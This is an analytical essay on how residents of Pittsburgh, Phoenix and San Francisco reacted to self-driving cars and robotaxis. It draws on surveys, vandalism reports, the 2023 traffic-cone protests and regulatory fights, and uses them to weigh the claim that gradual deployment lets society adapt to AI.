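# Public Backlash Against Robotaxis, Growing Acceptance, and What Both Show About Society Adapting to AI

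## The claim that gradual exposure lets society adapt

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver on board, within an area that regulators have approved. Passengers hail one through a phone app and press a button to start the trip. The software uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) to detect what is around the car. When the software cannot determine how to proceed, a remote worker can send it advice but does not drive the car.

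AI companies argue that releasing their technology step by step gives society time to adapt, and robotaxis are one of the few cases in which anyone can check that claim against what happened. They were the first AI systems that large numbers of city residents encountered on the street, whether or not they had chosen to use them. Some residents disabled the cars, slashed their tires or burned them. Many others became paying riders, and in San Francisco public support rose sharply within two years.

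### Where robotaxis run

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In October 2020, in the Phoenix area, it became the first company to offer the public rides without a safety driver. Its main American rival was Cruise, a startup that General Motors bought in 2016. Cruise opened its driverless cars to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for paid robotaxi service, allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and California regulators withdrew the company's permission to operate. Cruise no longer runs robotaxis, so most American evidence after 2023 is about Waymo.

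Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by the end of October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The 15 are Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Diego, Las Vegas, Denver, Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa did not open to everyone with the app until October 14 (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). About 11.3 million people live in the areas covered, up from 1.65 million in February 2024.

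Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total, and by mid-2026 it was giving about 500,000 a week. Most of them are in California. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) used CPUC data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, up 50% from September 2025.

Growth has not been smooth. Waymo started freeway trips for select riders in November 2025 and paused them for more than two months in mid-2026. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and Waymo went on to restrict its freeway driving elsewhere.

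Other companies have mattered less in the United States so far. Tesla runs cars without a human supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a supervisor on board. In China, the technology company Baidu runs its Apollo Go service in more than ten cities, and by August 2024 it had 400 fully driverless cars in Wuhan alone.

### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

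In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The paper argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. The company wanted to release successively more powerful systems and learn from operating them. It wrote that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place. People could also work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI argued that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, a quick cycle of release and correction would serve society better than plans made without that experience.

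By 2025 the idea had become a company principle at OpenAI. *How we think about safety and alignment* calls it iterative deployment, which means releasing successively more capable AI systems to the public in steps, so that developers and society learn from each one. The policy is meant to give society time to adapt, to help developers learn about safety and misuse, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. It rests on the premise that AI develops continuously. When OpenAI expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, it initially withheld its early language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of systems, in which experience with the current one is the best preparation for the next.

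OpenAI attached conditions to both statements. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted, and that slowing down might be important to give society enough time. In 2025 it added that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or a constrained setting. Neither statement provides a way to measure whether society has adapted, so supporters and critics of iterative deployment can each take the same events as confirmation of their view. OpenAI remarked that people in the field saw the release of ChatGPT as a detriment to safety or as a chance to learn, depending on what they already expected of AI progress.

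Robotaxis come closer to testing the claim, but they are a fairly easy case. Google worked on the technology for more than a decade before the public could ride without a safety driver. The cars stay inside mapped areas, anyone can see them, and a regulator can order them off a road. General AI systems have few of these features, and OpenAI expects the last stages of the transition to AGI to go quickly even if it starts slowly. If society failed to adapt to robotaxis, that would count against the general claim more than success would support it.

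### Kinds of exposure and kinds of acceptance

People are exposed to robotaxis in three ways. Riders travel in them. Bystanders share the street with them as pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers or firefighters trying to get past. Many other people know them only through the news, which covers fires and crashes more than uneventful trips. Riders and bystanders should be considered separately because bystanders, unlike riders, did not choose their exposure.

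Bystanders are also far more numerous. About 5.7 million people live in the parts of California that Waymo now serves. If each weekly ride in September had carried one resident, and nobody had ridden twice, about one resident in sixteen would have ridden in a given week. Bystanders' exposure can also grow while riders' exposure shrinks. Hubbard found that in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's rides in California fell 3% from the previous quarter while the miles its cars drove rose 18%, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard.

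Acceptance also takes three forms: political (willingness to allow the cars), attitudinal (a good opinion of them) and practical (willingness to ride in them). These often go together, but a person can have one without another. A cab driver may admire the engineering and still want the city to ban the cars. Someone who would never ride in a robotaxi may see no reason to forbid it to others, and a blind passenger may ride every day for the independence without liking the company. Ride counts therefore measure only use, and a poll on whether a city should permit the cars doesn't show how many supporters would ride in one.

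### Four claims in one

In OpenAI's argument, "adaptation" means several things, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another. The table separates four claims that can be tested against the robotaxi record.

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact makes attitudes more favorable | Approval rises where the cars run, and rises most among people who have the most contact with them | Approval rises just as fast in places without the cars; riders already liked the cars before their first ride; contact makes people more hostile |
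| Attitudes come to track the real risks | Opinion improves as the safety record improves, worsens after serious failures, and differs between companies and situations | Opinion climbs whatever the record; one vivid incident outweighs years of data |
| Institutions change their rules and procedures | Regulators, emergency services and companies revise their practice after a failure, and that failure becomes rarer | The same failure keeps happening; new rules exist only on paper |
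| People keep a real chance to refuse | Residents or their representatives can delay, limit or end a service, and sometimes do | Residents have no influence over the bodies that decide; the choice comes only after the service is too entrenched to remove |

OpenAI wrote that people would experience both benefits and downsides, but it did not promise that their attitudes would become favorable. A person who tries a technology, finds it lacking and turns against it has also adapted. The table includes the claim about favorable attitudes because rising approval is the easiest effect to measure, and so the easiest to mistake for the others. Higher approval among riders also may not result from riding. If riders think better of robotaxis than non-riders do, the rides may have persuaded them, or people who already liked the cars may have been more likely to book. Researchers call a difference that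 existed before the exposure a selection effect.

Tracking the risks is a stricter standard, and it corresponds to OpenAI's hope that people will understand what is happening. The fall of 2026 shows how much this standard requires of the public. Waymo's reported collisions in California, which include any contact, however minor, fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data that Hubbard examined. The freeway order came after that. A well-informed resident would have had reason to worry less about the cars in general but more about them near roadworks. An overall approval figure can't properly show either change, because the two would move it in opposite directions.

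Institutional adaptation means changing laws, emergency procedures, oversight or company practice in response to the technology. Most of what OpenAI says about regulation and adapting the economy belongs here, as does anything a government does for drivers who lose work. The freeway order is relevant to this kind of adaptation too. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the DMV cited a second incident on Highway 280 involving the California Highway Patrol. Video showed a Waymo car trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. Paoletto reports the department's finding that the cars kept driving into construction zones despite corrective actions, while Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. The regulator's response supports the claim that gradual exposure lets society adapt, but the failure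 of Waymo's own corrections counts against it. These incidents happened after six years of public driverless service on city streets, so lessons from one step do not automatically carry over to the next.

The chance to refuse gets the least attention of any part of the argument. OpenAI wanted people to figure out collectively what they want, but that has little point if nobody can act on the answer. Riders can refuse by deleting the app, but bystanders have to go through permits, laws and elections. In California, two state bodies, the DMV and the CPUC, issue the permits, so a city that objects has to persuade the state. Companies also lobby, and Waymo spent $2 million on lobbying in the United States in the first half of 2026. In London, by contrast, permission comes before exposure. Waymo had planned to start commercial service there in September 2026, but in the middle of that month Popa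 (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, reported that the company still had no permit. The delay is not a refusal, but it leaves the authorities free to say no before the cars arrive.

### Why approval can rise without adaptation

Suppose that approval of robotaxis in a city rises by thirty points in two years. This is incomplete evidence on whether contact improves attitudes, since approval might have risen because the operator with the worst reputation left town. It is almost no evidence on the other three claims. It doesn't show whether the fire department has a procedure for moving a stalled car, or whether residents chose to accept a service they could have stopped or resigned themselves to one they couldn't.

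Habituation can also be mistaken for adaptation. People habituate when they stop reacting to something because it has become familiar, without learning anything about its risks. People who live beside a railway stop hearing the trains, but they don't learn whether the signals work. Both habituation and adaptation would bring fewer complaints, fewer attacks on the cars and better poll numbers. Habituation would do so even if the cars were dangerous, as long as the dangers were rare enough that most people never saw one.

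Riders learn a lot from experience about a robotaxi's comfort, convenience and behavior at crosswalks, but almost nothing about its chance of crashing, because collisions are rare. At 6.0 collisions per million miles, a Waymo car has one about every 167,000 miles. The average California trip with a passenger aboard is 4.25 miles, so a rider should expect one collision in roughly 39,000 trips, if those miles carry the same risk as empty ones. Someone who rode twice a day would go more than fifty years, on average, before a collision, and longer before a serious one. Nearly all riders would notice no difference if the fleet were twice as dangerous. If public attitudes do come to match the risks, people must be learning about those risks from published crash figures, or from reporters and regulators who read them.

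Evidence could in principle distinguish learning from habituation. People who have learned about the cars should be able to say which company has the better record or in which conditions the cars do badly, and their opinion should change when the record does. People who have merely got used to the cars should be unable to answer such questions, and they should keep approving of them even if performance slowly worsens without making the news.

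## Pittsburgh and Phoenix: the first cities to live with the cars

Residents of Pittsburgh and the Phoenix suburbs were among the first people to encounter self-driving cars in everyday traffic. Uber started testing in Pittsburgh in September 2016, and Waymo began around Phoenix at about the same time. Nearly all the test cars carried a safety driver, an employee ready to take over, so they were not yet robotaxis. Some residents rode in them, but the early record in both cities is mostly about bystanders.

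### Pittsburgh's cyclists and pedestrians

Bike Pittsburgh (BikePGH), a local group that campaigns for safer cycling and walking, twice surveyed people outside the cars. For *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017), it first emailed its 2,900 donor-members, and 321 replied. It then opened the questionnaire to everyone through its website, social media and a few news articles, and another 798 people answered, bringing the total to 1,119. *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) had 795 respondents, nearly half of whom said they were members.

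Between the 2017 and 2019 surveys, the share of respondents who had met a self-driving car while cycling rose from 35% to 53%, and the share who had met one while walking rose from 46% to 61%. Respondents in 2017 already felt a little safer sharing the road with self-driving cars than with human drivers. The difference was slightly larger in 2019, partly because they felt less safe around human drivers than before. About 70% approved of Pittsburgh as a test site in 2019 and 19% disapproved, which BikePGH describes as no significant change from 2017. The 70% probably includes lukewarm answers, since the trade publication MediaPost put the share who "approve" at 48% in 2019 and 49% in 2017.

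The written comments changed more than the percentages. In 2017 many people found the cars' cautious driving disorienting. One person was used to aggressive drivers and could usually guess what they would do. Another asked, "how do i know if AI sees me?" By 2019 the typical encounter was "unremarkable", and complaints about cars passing too close to cyclists had become rare. BikePGH suggests that the technology or the safety drivers may have improved, people may have had fewer bad experiences, or they may have got used to the cars. The survey can't separate that last explanation, habituation, from the others.

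Some of the 2019 comments do show knowledge of a specific risk. On Railroad Street, two sets of train tracks cross the road at a sharp angle, and cyclists have to swing across the lane to meet the rails squarely and avoid falling. Several cyclists wrote that Argo AI's test cars passed them at the wrong moment or failed to slow down while they did this. They could say where the cars did badly and why, which suggests learning rather than habituation. But they were only a few people who rode that street regularly.

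### What a self-selected sample can show

These respondents chose to answer rather than being randomly selected, and many heard of the survey because they already followed a cycling group. Only 11% of the members BikePGH emailed in 2017 replied. In 2019, 73% of respondents said they followed news about self-driving cars to a large or moderate extent, and fewer than 5% were under 24. We therefore could not estimate from such surveys what share of Pittsburghers approved of the cars, even with a larger sample.

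The survey responses can show that people had certain experiences and opinions, including encounters with hazards that no official body was recording. They also show that a group with good reason to be hostile to self-driving cars mostly was not. BikePGH has spent years opposing streets designed around cars, yet in 2017 its members disapproved of testing in Pittsburgh less often than other respondents did.

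Comparing the two years is riskier because different people answered. Members' emailed replies made up 29% of the first sample, though a few members may also have answered the public round, and members made up nearly half of the second. Members were the more approving group in 2017, so their larger share should have raised overall approval. Approval may therefore have fallen slightly among everyone else, even though the total stayed flat.

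Uber stopped testing on the street in March 2018, and after that most encounters in Pittsburgh were with Argo AI's cars. Some of the improvement in 2019 may therefore reflect people's opinions of Argo rather than a change in their opinions of Uber.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Uber stopped because one of its test cars had struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian walking with a bicycle in Tempe, near Phoenix. Her death was close to the accident that cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh, where Uber had been running the same program, had most reason to fear. In the 2019 survey, about 60% said the death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with self-driving cars, while 37% said their opinion had worsened and nearly 3% said it had improved.

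In the comments that BikePGH published, respondents directed most of their anger at Uber. They accused the company of careless testing and of shifting the blame, first onto Herzberg and then onto the safety driver. Several wrote that their view of the technology had not changed but that they no longer trusted the people running it. One respondent had cared little about the crash at first, reasoning that human drivers kill people all the time, but took it more seriously after news reports that the car had detected Herzberg and done nothing to avoid her.

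These comments are modest evidence that people's attitudes can reflect real risks. The people who wrote them distinguished between companies, and at least one changed their mind when new facts came out. But BikePGH doesn't say how many respondents blamed Uber and how many blamed the technology, and people who follow the subject closely are the most likely to make that distinction.

Approval of the test site stayed level even though 37% reported a worse opinion. These results are compatible because a person can think less of the cars than before and still want the city to host the tests, perhaps for the new industry, which many respondents mentioned. The 37% figure also depends on people's memory of their earlier opinions, which nobody had measured individually.

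Officials in Pittsburgh relied mostly on voluntary measures. When Uber announced plans to return, Mayor Bill Peduto asked companies to keep their cars to 25 miles per hour in autonomous mode. Uber came back in July 2018 with humans driving. The city issued voluntary guidelines that month, according to the timeline in BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicles*, and the state transportation department published guidance on testing. BikePGH noted that the city might not have had the power to pass a binding law.

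Respondents divided evenly between yes, no and not sure on the 25-mile limit, and again on requiring two safety drivers in each car. But they overwhelmingly agreed that companies should have to report safety incidents to the authorities, even those too minor for a police report. The way companies answered complaints had been the biggest criticism in the first survey. In 2017 a cyclist had told Uber he believed one of its cars had hit him with its side mirror, and the company denied it. BikePGH set up its own online form for reports because there was nowhere else to send them. The form was a kind of institutional adaptation, but it left a cycling charity doing a regulator's work without the power to make companies answer.

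### Does contact cause confidence?

BikePGH concluded in 2017 that the more experience people have with the cars, the more likely they are to accept them, but its figures give only weak support for this. Among its members, about 10% disapproved of the test site whether or not they had cycled alongside a self-driving car. Among other respondents, 16% of those who had done so disapproved, compared with 20% of those who had not. A four-point gap between groups of a few hundred people could easily arise by chance.

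The group released its raw data, and two peer-reviewed studies of it found firmer associations on other questions. *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues, 2019) found that respondents who had interacted with the cars expected significantly larger safety benefits from them than other respondents did. The result was the same for cyclists and pedestrians. *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles* (Rahman, Dey and colleagues, 2023) used both years of data and an ordered probit model, which estimates how each factor is related to answers on a ranked scale while holding the others constant. People with more exposure to the cars felt safer sharing the road with them. People who wanted stricter regulation felt less safe, as did those whose opinion had worsened after Herzberg's death.

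Penmetsa and colleagues recommended that lawmakers allow more testing on public roads, because the interaction "will positively affect people's perceptions". Their data cannot support this recommendation, because the association may be a selection effect. People enthusiastic about the technology are more likely to recognize a test car, remember it and perhaps choose a street where the cars run, while people afraid of the cars may stay away. A statistical model can adjust for differences the questionnaire recorded, such as views on regulation, but not for how interested or nervous people were before the cars arrived. To measure the effect of contact, researchers would have to question the same people before and after the cars arrived, and compare them with similar people in places without the cars.

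The lack of change in approval between 2017 and 2019 also does not prove that contact has no effect. The share of respondents who had cycled alongside the cars rose by 18 points. If that experience lowered disapproval by four points, disapproval in the whole sample would have fallen by only 0.72 points (0.18 × 4). Two surveys of this size could not have detected so small a change.

Another problem with the recommendation, which better data would not fix, is that it treats favorable opinion as the goal. If contact makes people more confident than the cars' safety record justifies, more contact makes their judgment worse.

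A later state survey reached beyond cyclists and their friends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported research by Pennsylvania's transportation department in which 31% of Pittsburghers held a "very positive" opinion of autonomous vehicles, compared with 11% of people elsewhere in the state. Living near the cars may have improved opinions, but the gap may also reflect the fact that the state's self-driving companies and their jobs are in Pittsburgh. Without a figure from before 2016, nobody can tell how much of the gap already existed.

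Comparisons with the whole country are weaker still. When the second BikePGH survey came out, Brambila's *Pittsburgh residents don't fear driverless vehicles, survey says* compared its results with national polls that found most drivers distrustful. But those polls often ask about riding in a self-driving car. For example, in a 2020 survey cited by the Inquirer, only 14% of regular U.S. drivers said they were comfortable with that idea. BikePGH instead asked people to compare self-driving cars with the human drivers around them, and Pittsburgh's cyclists had a low opinion of those drivers.

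### The attacks in Chandler

In Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, the same kind of contact drove some people to violence. KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019) cites a Chandler police detective's count of at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vans since 2017. Most of the details come from police reports described by The Arizona Republic and then by The New York Times, whose article the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted in January 2019. In October 2018, someone walked out of a park at midday, slashed the tire of a van waiting at an intersection and disappeared on foot. Others threw rocks. One man threatened the employee inside a van with a length of plastic pipe. Another pointed a revolver at a van as it passed his driveway, and later pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct, the Miami Herald reported. A Jeep driver forced vans off the road at least six times,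 once by driving straight at one until it stopped.

These attacks endangered the safety drivers on board, whereas the cars that vandals slashed and burned years later in San Francisco and Los Angeles were empty. Ryan Randazzo, who covered the attacks for The Arizona Republic, explained in KGOU's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019) that the Jeep's maneuvers made the safety driver take over from the software during an emergency, and that the handover itself was dangerous.

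The count of attacks is a poor measure of local opinion because it could overstate or understate hostility. Some people attacked more than once, so there were fewer attackers than attacks. Phoenix New Times reported that one elderly man threw rocks on four occasions in September 2017 alone. Other attacks were probably never reported to the police. Safety drivers told officers that Waymo preferred not to prosecute, and officers noted that the company was often unwilling to hand over video. Waymo denied that it was avoiding bad publicity and said it reported incidents it considered dangerous. It also pointed out that its vans drove more than 25,000 miles a day in Arizona.

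Attackers and other objectors said they disliked having the technology tested on their streets, were uncomfortable with vans that carried cameras and parked outside their homes for long periods, or worried about drivers' jobs. The man with the revolver said he despised driverless cars and mentioned Herzberg's death, but Randazzo noted that some of the attacks came before it. He also found that almost none followed a driving mistake, the kind of thing that sets off ordinary road rage.

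The couple who owned the Jeep said that a van had nearly hit their 10-year-old son while he was playing in a cul-de-sac. They also complained about a lack of consent. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," the wife told the Times. A better safety record would not resolve that second complaint.

Chandler residents who felt this way had few legitimate ways to refuse the vans, which matters if the chance to refuse is part of adaptation. In 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had ordered state agencies to "undertake any steps necessary" to support self-driving vehicles, and Axios reports that politicians of both parties have promoted the state as welcoming to them ever since. Some residents called the police when they saw a van. In August 2018 a drunk man blocked a Waymo van by standing in the street and told an officer that he was sick of the vans driving through his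 neighborhood. The employee inside declined to press charges and said that Waymo preferred to stop sending vans to the area, which was what the man wanted.

Chandler also counts against the simple version of the claim that contact makes attitudes more favorable. These people had more contact with the cars than almost anyone in the country, and they resented it. But they were a handful of people in a large suburb, and the average resident may have come to view the cars more favorably.

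### Phoenix after years of paid service

Waymo opened a ride service to the public in December 2018, at first with safety drivers, and opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020. In August 2021, Tech Brew (2021) reported that residents in or near the service area, which was slightly larger than San Francisco, might be used to seeing the vans but were much less likely to have ridden in one. Waymo had said the service provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week during the pandemic.

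The best evidence on riders comes from a six-month trial that ended in March 2020. Valley Metro, the regional transit agency, added Waymo's cars to a program of subsidized rides for disabled people and adults aged 65 and over. Stopher, Magassy and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of the Valley Metro–Waymo Automated Vehicle RideChoice Mobility on Demand*, surveyed participants before, during and after the trial. Participants felt safe and rated the cars above the program's usual taxis and ride-hailing services for waiting time, travel time, convenience and comfort. They also made trips they would not otherwise have made. Most felt positive about having self-driving cars on the roads. But participants were volunteers who had to be able to walk and to travel within Waymo's mapped area. The trial therefore shows that the service was useful to people who wanted to try it, but provides little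 evidence about other residents.

The most quotable figures on those neighbors' opinions come from Waymo and are weak evidence. Waymo's *Seeing is believing* describes a survey of just over 200 Phoenix residents, conducted during the pandemic, in which nearly three in four supported self-driving cars on local roads. Waymo took this as a sign that people who know more about the technology accept it more. But everyone in the results had identified themselves as both informed about the technology and favorable toward it, so the survey can't show whether knowledge increases acceptance. If anything, it is surprising that about a quarter of these people did not support the cars on their own roads. Waymo later cited the same result in *Examples of Automation That Raised Eyebrows Before Becoming Mainstream*, where it called the respondents "well-informed" and left out that they were favorable.

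A second company survey, Waymo's *What does Metro Phoenix think of autonomous driving?* (2022), had more than 500 respondents. Of these, 70% thought the technology would improve road safety, over half were willing to ride without a driver, and 9.3% had already ridden in a self-driving car. Waymo doesn't explain how it found the respondents. In the earlier survey, 14% had ridden in a self-driving car, but the two surveys covered different groups and selected them differently, so comparing these figures can't show a trend in ridership or acceptance.

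TOMNET (2022), an independent transportation research center at Arizona State University, also ran a detailed survey of travel habits and attitudes toward autonomous vehicles in Greater Phoenix. But a single survey can't show change, and no independent pollster appears to have asked Phoenix residents the same questions over the years. Although Phoenix has had driverless service longer than any other American city, independent surveys therefore don't show whether its residents came to like the cars, learned their risks or stopped noticing them.

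More is known about local officials. Mike O'Shaughnessy, deputy director for operations at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport, told Governing (*Making Way for Robotaxis*, 2026) that he had not wanted robotaxis on his roads because he expected them to cause problems. After hundreds of thousands of pickups and drop-offs, he became an advocate. He is only one official, but his job let him see whether the problems he expected occurred, which few residents can do.

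The city also wrote procedures for the cars. Phoenix's mayor, Kate Gallego, lists them in *Autonomous Vehicle Zone* (2025), her entry in a contest for policy ideas. Police and firefighters have standard protocols for the cars, can talk to the company's remote operators and can mark off emergency zones for the cars to avoid. A mayor's contest entry is good evidence that the procedures exist, but it isn't enough to establish how well they work at the scene of a fire.

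## San Francisco in 2023: traffic cones and the fight over permits

The people who attacked vans in Chandler mostly acted alone, but in San Francisco an organized group stopped driverless cars without damaging them. Cruise and Waymo had hundreds of these cars on the city's streets by the summer of 2023. The group timed its protest to a California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decision on whether the companies could charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour.

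### The Week of Cone

Safe Street Rebel was an anonymous group that campaigned for cycling, walking and public transit. According to the neighborhood news site Mission Local (2023), the group first drew publicity in 2021, when it fought the reopening of a coastal road to cars. Quite a few members worked in the tech industry. They objected to robotaxis partly because they objected to cars. In Disconnect's *Stopping robotaxis with traffic cones*, one activist said the group considered all cars bad, with or without a human driver. The activist wanted free transit and more streets for pedestrians, and expected robotaxis to follow the pattern of Uber and Lyft, which had promised to reduce congestion but, according to the county transportation authority, caused most of the city's new congestion.

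The group found its tactic by chance when a few members at Critical Mass, a mass bicycle ride, saw a driverless car that had stopped with a traffic cone on its hood. On July 5, 2023, the group posted a video announcing a "Week of Cone" ahead of the CPUC vote scheduled for July 13. According to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, the group told people to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the hood. The activist told Disconnect that most people had not known about the vote.

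That week the commission postponed its decision to August 10, which the group took as a sign that the campaign was working. The campaign may have helped, but Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* (2023) attributes the postponement to a commissioner's request, and city officials had been pressing for a delay through official channels.

A Mission Local reporter spent the evening of July 8 with four members of the group, who waited on bicycles along a popular bike route and stopped three robotaxis. They had agreed to avoid bus stops, intersections and cars with passengers. They broke the last rule once by mistake, because a Waymo's dark windows hid the woman inside, and she swore at them. On their best night that week they stopped about ten cars. The publicity was far greater than the disruption, since one of the group's posts had already drawn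 4.6 million views.

A robotaxi with a traffic cone placed on it turned on its hazard lights and stayed still until someone came to free it. Accounts differ on why. Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) reported that the cone blocked the car's sensors, while Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) reported that Waymo called the activists' understanding of its cars incorrect and that neither company answered NPR's questions on the subject.

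Both explanations fit the common practice of designing cars to stop when their software can't make sense of a situation. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who studied open-source driving software, told NPR that developers make such programs very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. The cars may then fail to drive even when it is safe. This caution could also explain many of the stalls that happened without a cone.

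Waymo called coning vandalism and promised to report it to the police. Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but warned that obstructing its cars could cause congestion. It also pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and the two million meals it had delivered to people short of food. A police spokesperson knew of no arrests for coning, according to Carlist's *Grassroots Movement Rebels Against Robotaxis In San Francisco* (2023). Even the city's transit agency, which was fighting the companies' expansion, refused to endorse the tactic because it didn't want more disabled cars on the streets.

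### Stalled cars, fire engines and cameras

The best evidence for the complaints comes from the city. In *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), the city's transit agency, SFMTA, and two other city bodies counted reported incidents involving driverless cars: 24 in January 2023, 29 in February, 93 in March and 87 in April. Cruise's monthly count had risen from about 14 in the second half of 2022 to more than 38. Cars stopped in traffic lanes, blocked buses and light-rail trains, and drove into construction zones. On March 21, two Cruise cars drove through tape that closed a street after a storm, and one became tangled in fallen transit power lines. Two days later, another Cruise car ran into the back of a bus, and the company recalled 300 vehicles.

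These counts don't establish that each car was getting worse. Waymo was expanding its driverless service in early 2023, and people may have reported more incidents as they heard about others, but the city believed that most incidents went unreported. It noticed that 62% of the Cruise incidents with a recorded time fell between 7 p.m. and midnight, but could not tell whether the cause was darkness, paying passengers or the number of cars out during those hours.

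The fire department had the most serious complaint. On January 23, 2023, a Cruise car drove into the scene of a fire, and a firefighter could stop it only by banging on the hood and smashing a window. Other cars ran over hoses or blocked engines. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson counted 66 incidents since May 2022, as Taylor reported in July. Other totals are hard to reconcile with hers. The Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco* (2023) reported 55 over a year and a half, while NPR reported 55 in six months. The city's May filing included 18 written reports, which it described as a subset. The incidents clearly kept happening, but none of these totals shows how long the delays lasted or whether they harmed anyone.

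Both companies replied that their cars were safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles without killing anyone. That record was weak evidence, because American drivers kill fewer than two people per 100 million miles, so humans would also normally drive a few million miles without a death. It also didn't address the fire department's complaint, because a robotaxi that stalls in front of a fire engine without hitting anything doesn't appear in the crash figures.

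Privacy was another grievance. Safe Street Rebel called the cars a "surveillance nightmare" because their cameras recorded everyone they passed. Residents worried about how the companies would use the images and about police access to them. This complaint was mostly about how people might misuse the footage, so making the cars stall less often would not have resolved it.

### The objection that nobody had asked

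"Hell no, we do not consent to this," Safe Street Rebel said in one video. Residents writing to the CPUC called themselves guinea pigs and lab rats, the same complaint the Jeep's owners in Chandler had made. One San Franciscan added that the companies would keep the profits from a technology they had improved by testing it around people without paying them.

Governments decide on everyone's behalf who may use the road, so pedestrians aren't asked to consent to learner drivers or delivery trucks. But San Francisco's own agencies opposed the robotaxi expansion, and the decision belonged to five state commissioners, all appointed by the governor. Local authorities could give a driverless car a parking ticket, but California law provided no way to cite one for a moving violation such as running a red light. In 48 Hills' *Cruise and Waymo are finding widespread opposition*, Jackie Fielder, a candidate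 for the city's Board of Supervisors, proposed that voters decide on any experiment on public infrastructure.

The state also has a democratic mandate, and the CPUC maintained that the law had given it authority over passenger carriers, which it would not hand to cities. The dispute was therefore partly about whether the state's voters or the city's should decide. Most Californians might accept robotaxis that most San Franciscans, who had to share their streets with them, would refuse.

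Residents had good reason to call the service an experiment. In its *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023), the CPUC said it was too early for the environmental review that the city wanted because "we need the data this step will generate." OpenAI likewise argues for iterative deployment, in which a company releases a system and then learns from its use.

### The August vote

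In June 2022, Cruise received a permit to charge for driverless rides, initially with 30 cars on selected streets at night. That December it applied to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Cruise and Waymo could already give free driverless rides across San Francisco day and night (CPUC, 2023), so refusing the new permits would have denied them fares without taking any cars off the street. But fares made a large fleet worthwhile, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was talking about thousands of cars.

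The city asked for limits on robotaxis rather than a ban. It wanted the commission to keep paid service away from downtown and peak hours, limit growth to fixed increments and publish data on the cars' performance before each expansion. This approach was also gradual, but with smaller steps than the companies wanted and a test between them. Cruise replied that it had already started small, and that the DMV was responsible for judging how well its cars drove.

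The commission largely agreed with Cruise. Its 2020 rules required a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan but set no standard for the cars' past performance, and it left the DMV to decide whether the cars could drive safely. It conceded that stalled cars and interference with firefighters were hazards, but it called the city's incidents "anecdotes" and set no limit on hours, area or fleet size. The city's evidence was anecdotal partly because the rules didn't require companies to report unplanned stops. The commission had begun work on better reporting in May 2023 but voted before finishing it.

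The commission and the city also disagreed about crashes. The commission described Cruise's safety record as good because the company had reported five collisions under its permit for paid driverless rides, none with injuries. The city pointed out that this permit covered at most 10% of Cruise's miles, and that five collisions in 87,283 miles was about one every 17,500. It also found four injury crashes in the roughly 790,000 miles Cruise drove under all its permits from June to November 2022. That is 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with a national average of 80 injuries.

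The commission answered that the sample was tiny and that a national average covers very different roads from San Francisco's. Three of the four crashes happened with a safety driver on board, and in three of the four another road user struck the Cruise car from behind. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since four crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate of roughly 140 to 1,300 per 100 million miles, a range entirely above 80. The choice of comparison could still explain much of the gap. A robotaxi hit from behind could also be at fault, because federal investigators had noted that sudden, unnecessary stops by self-driving cars seemed to cause many such crashes. Neither side could show whether Cruise was safer than the city's human drivers. Commissioner John Reynolds admitted this in the CPUC's announcement, although he voted for the expansion.

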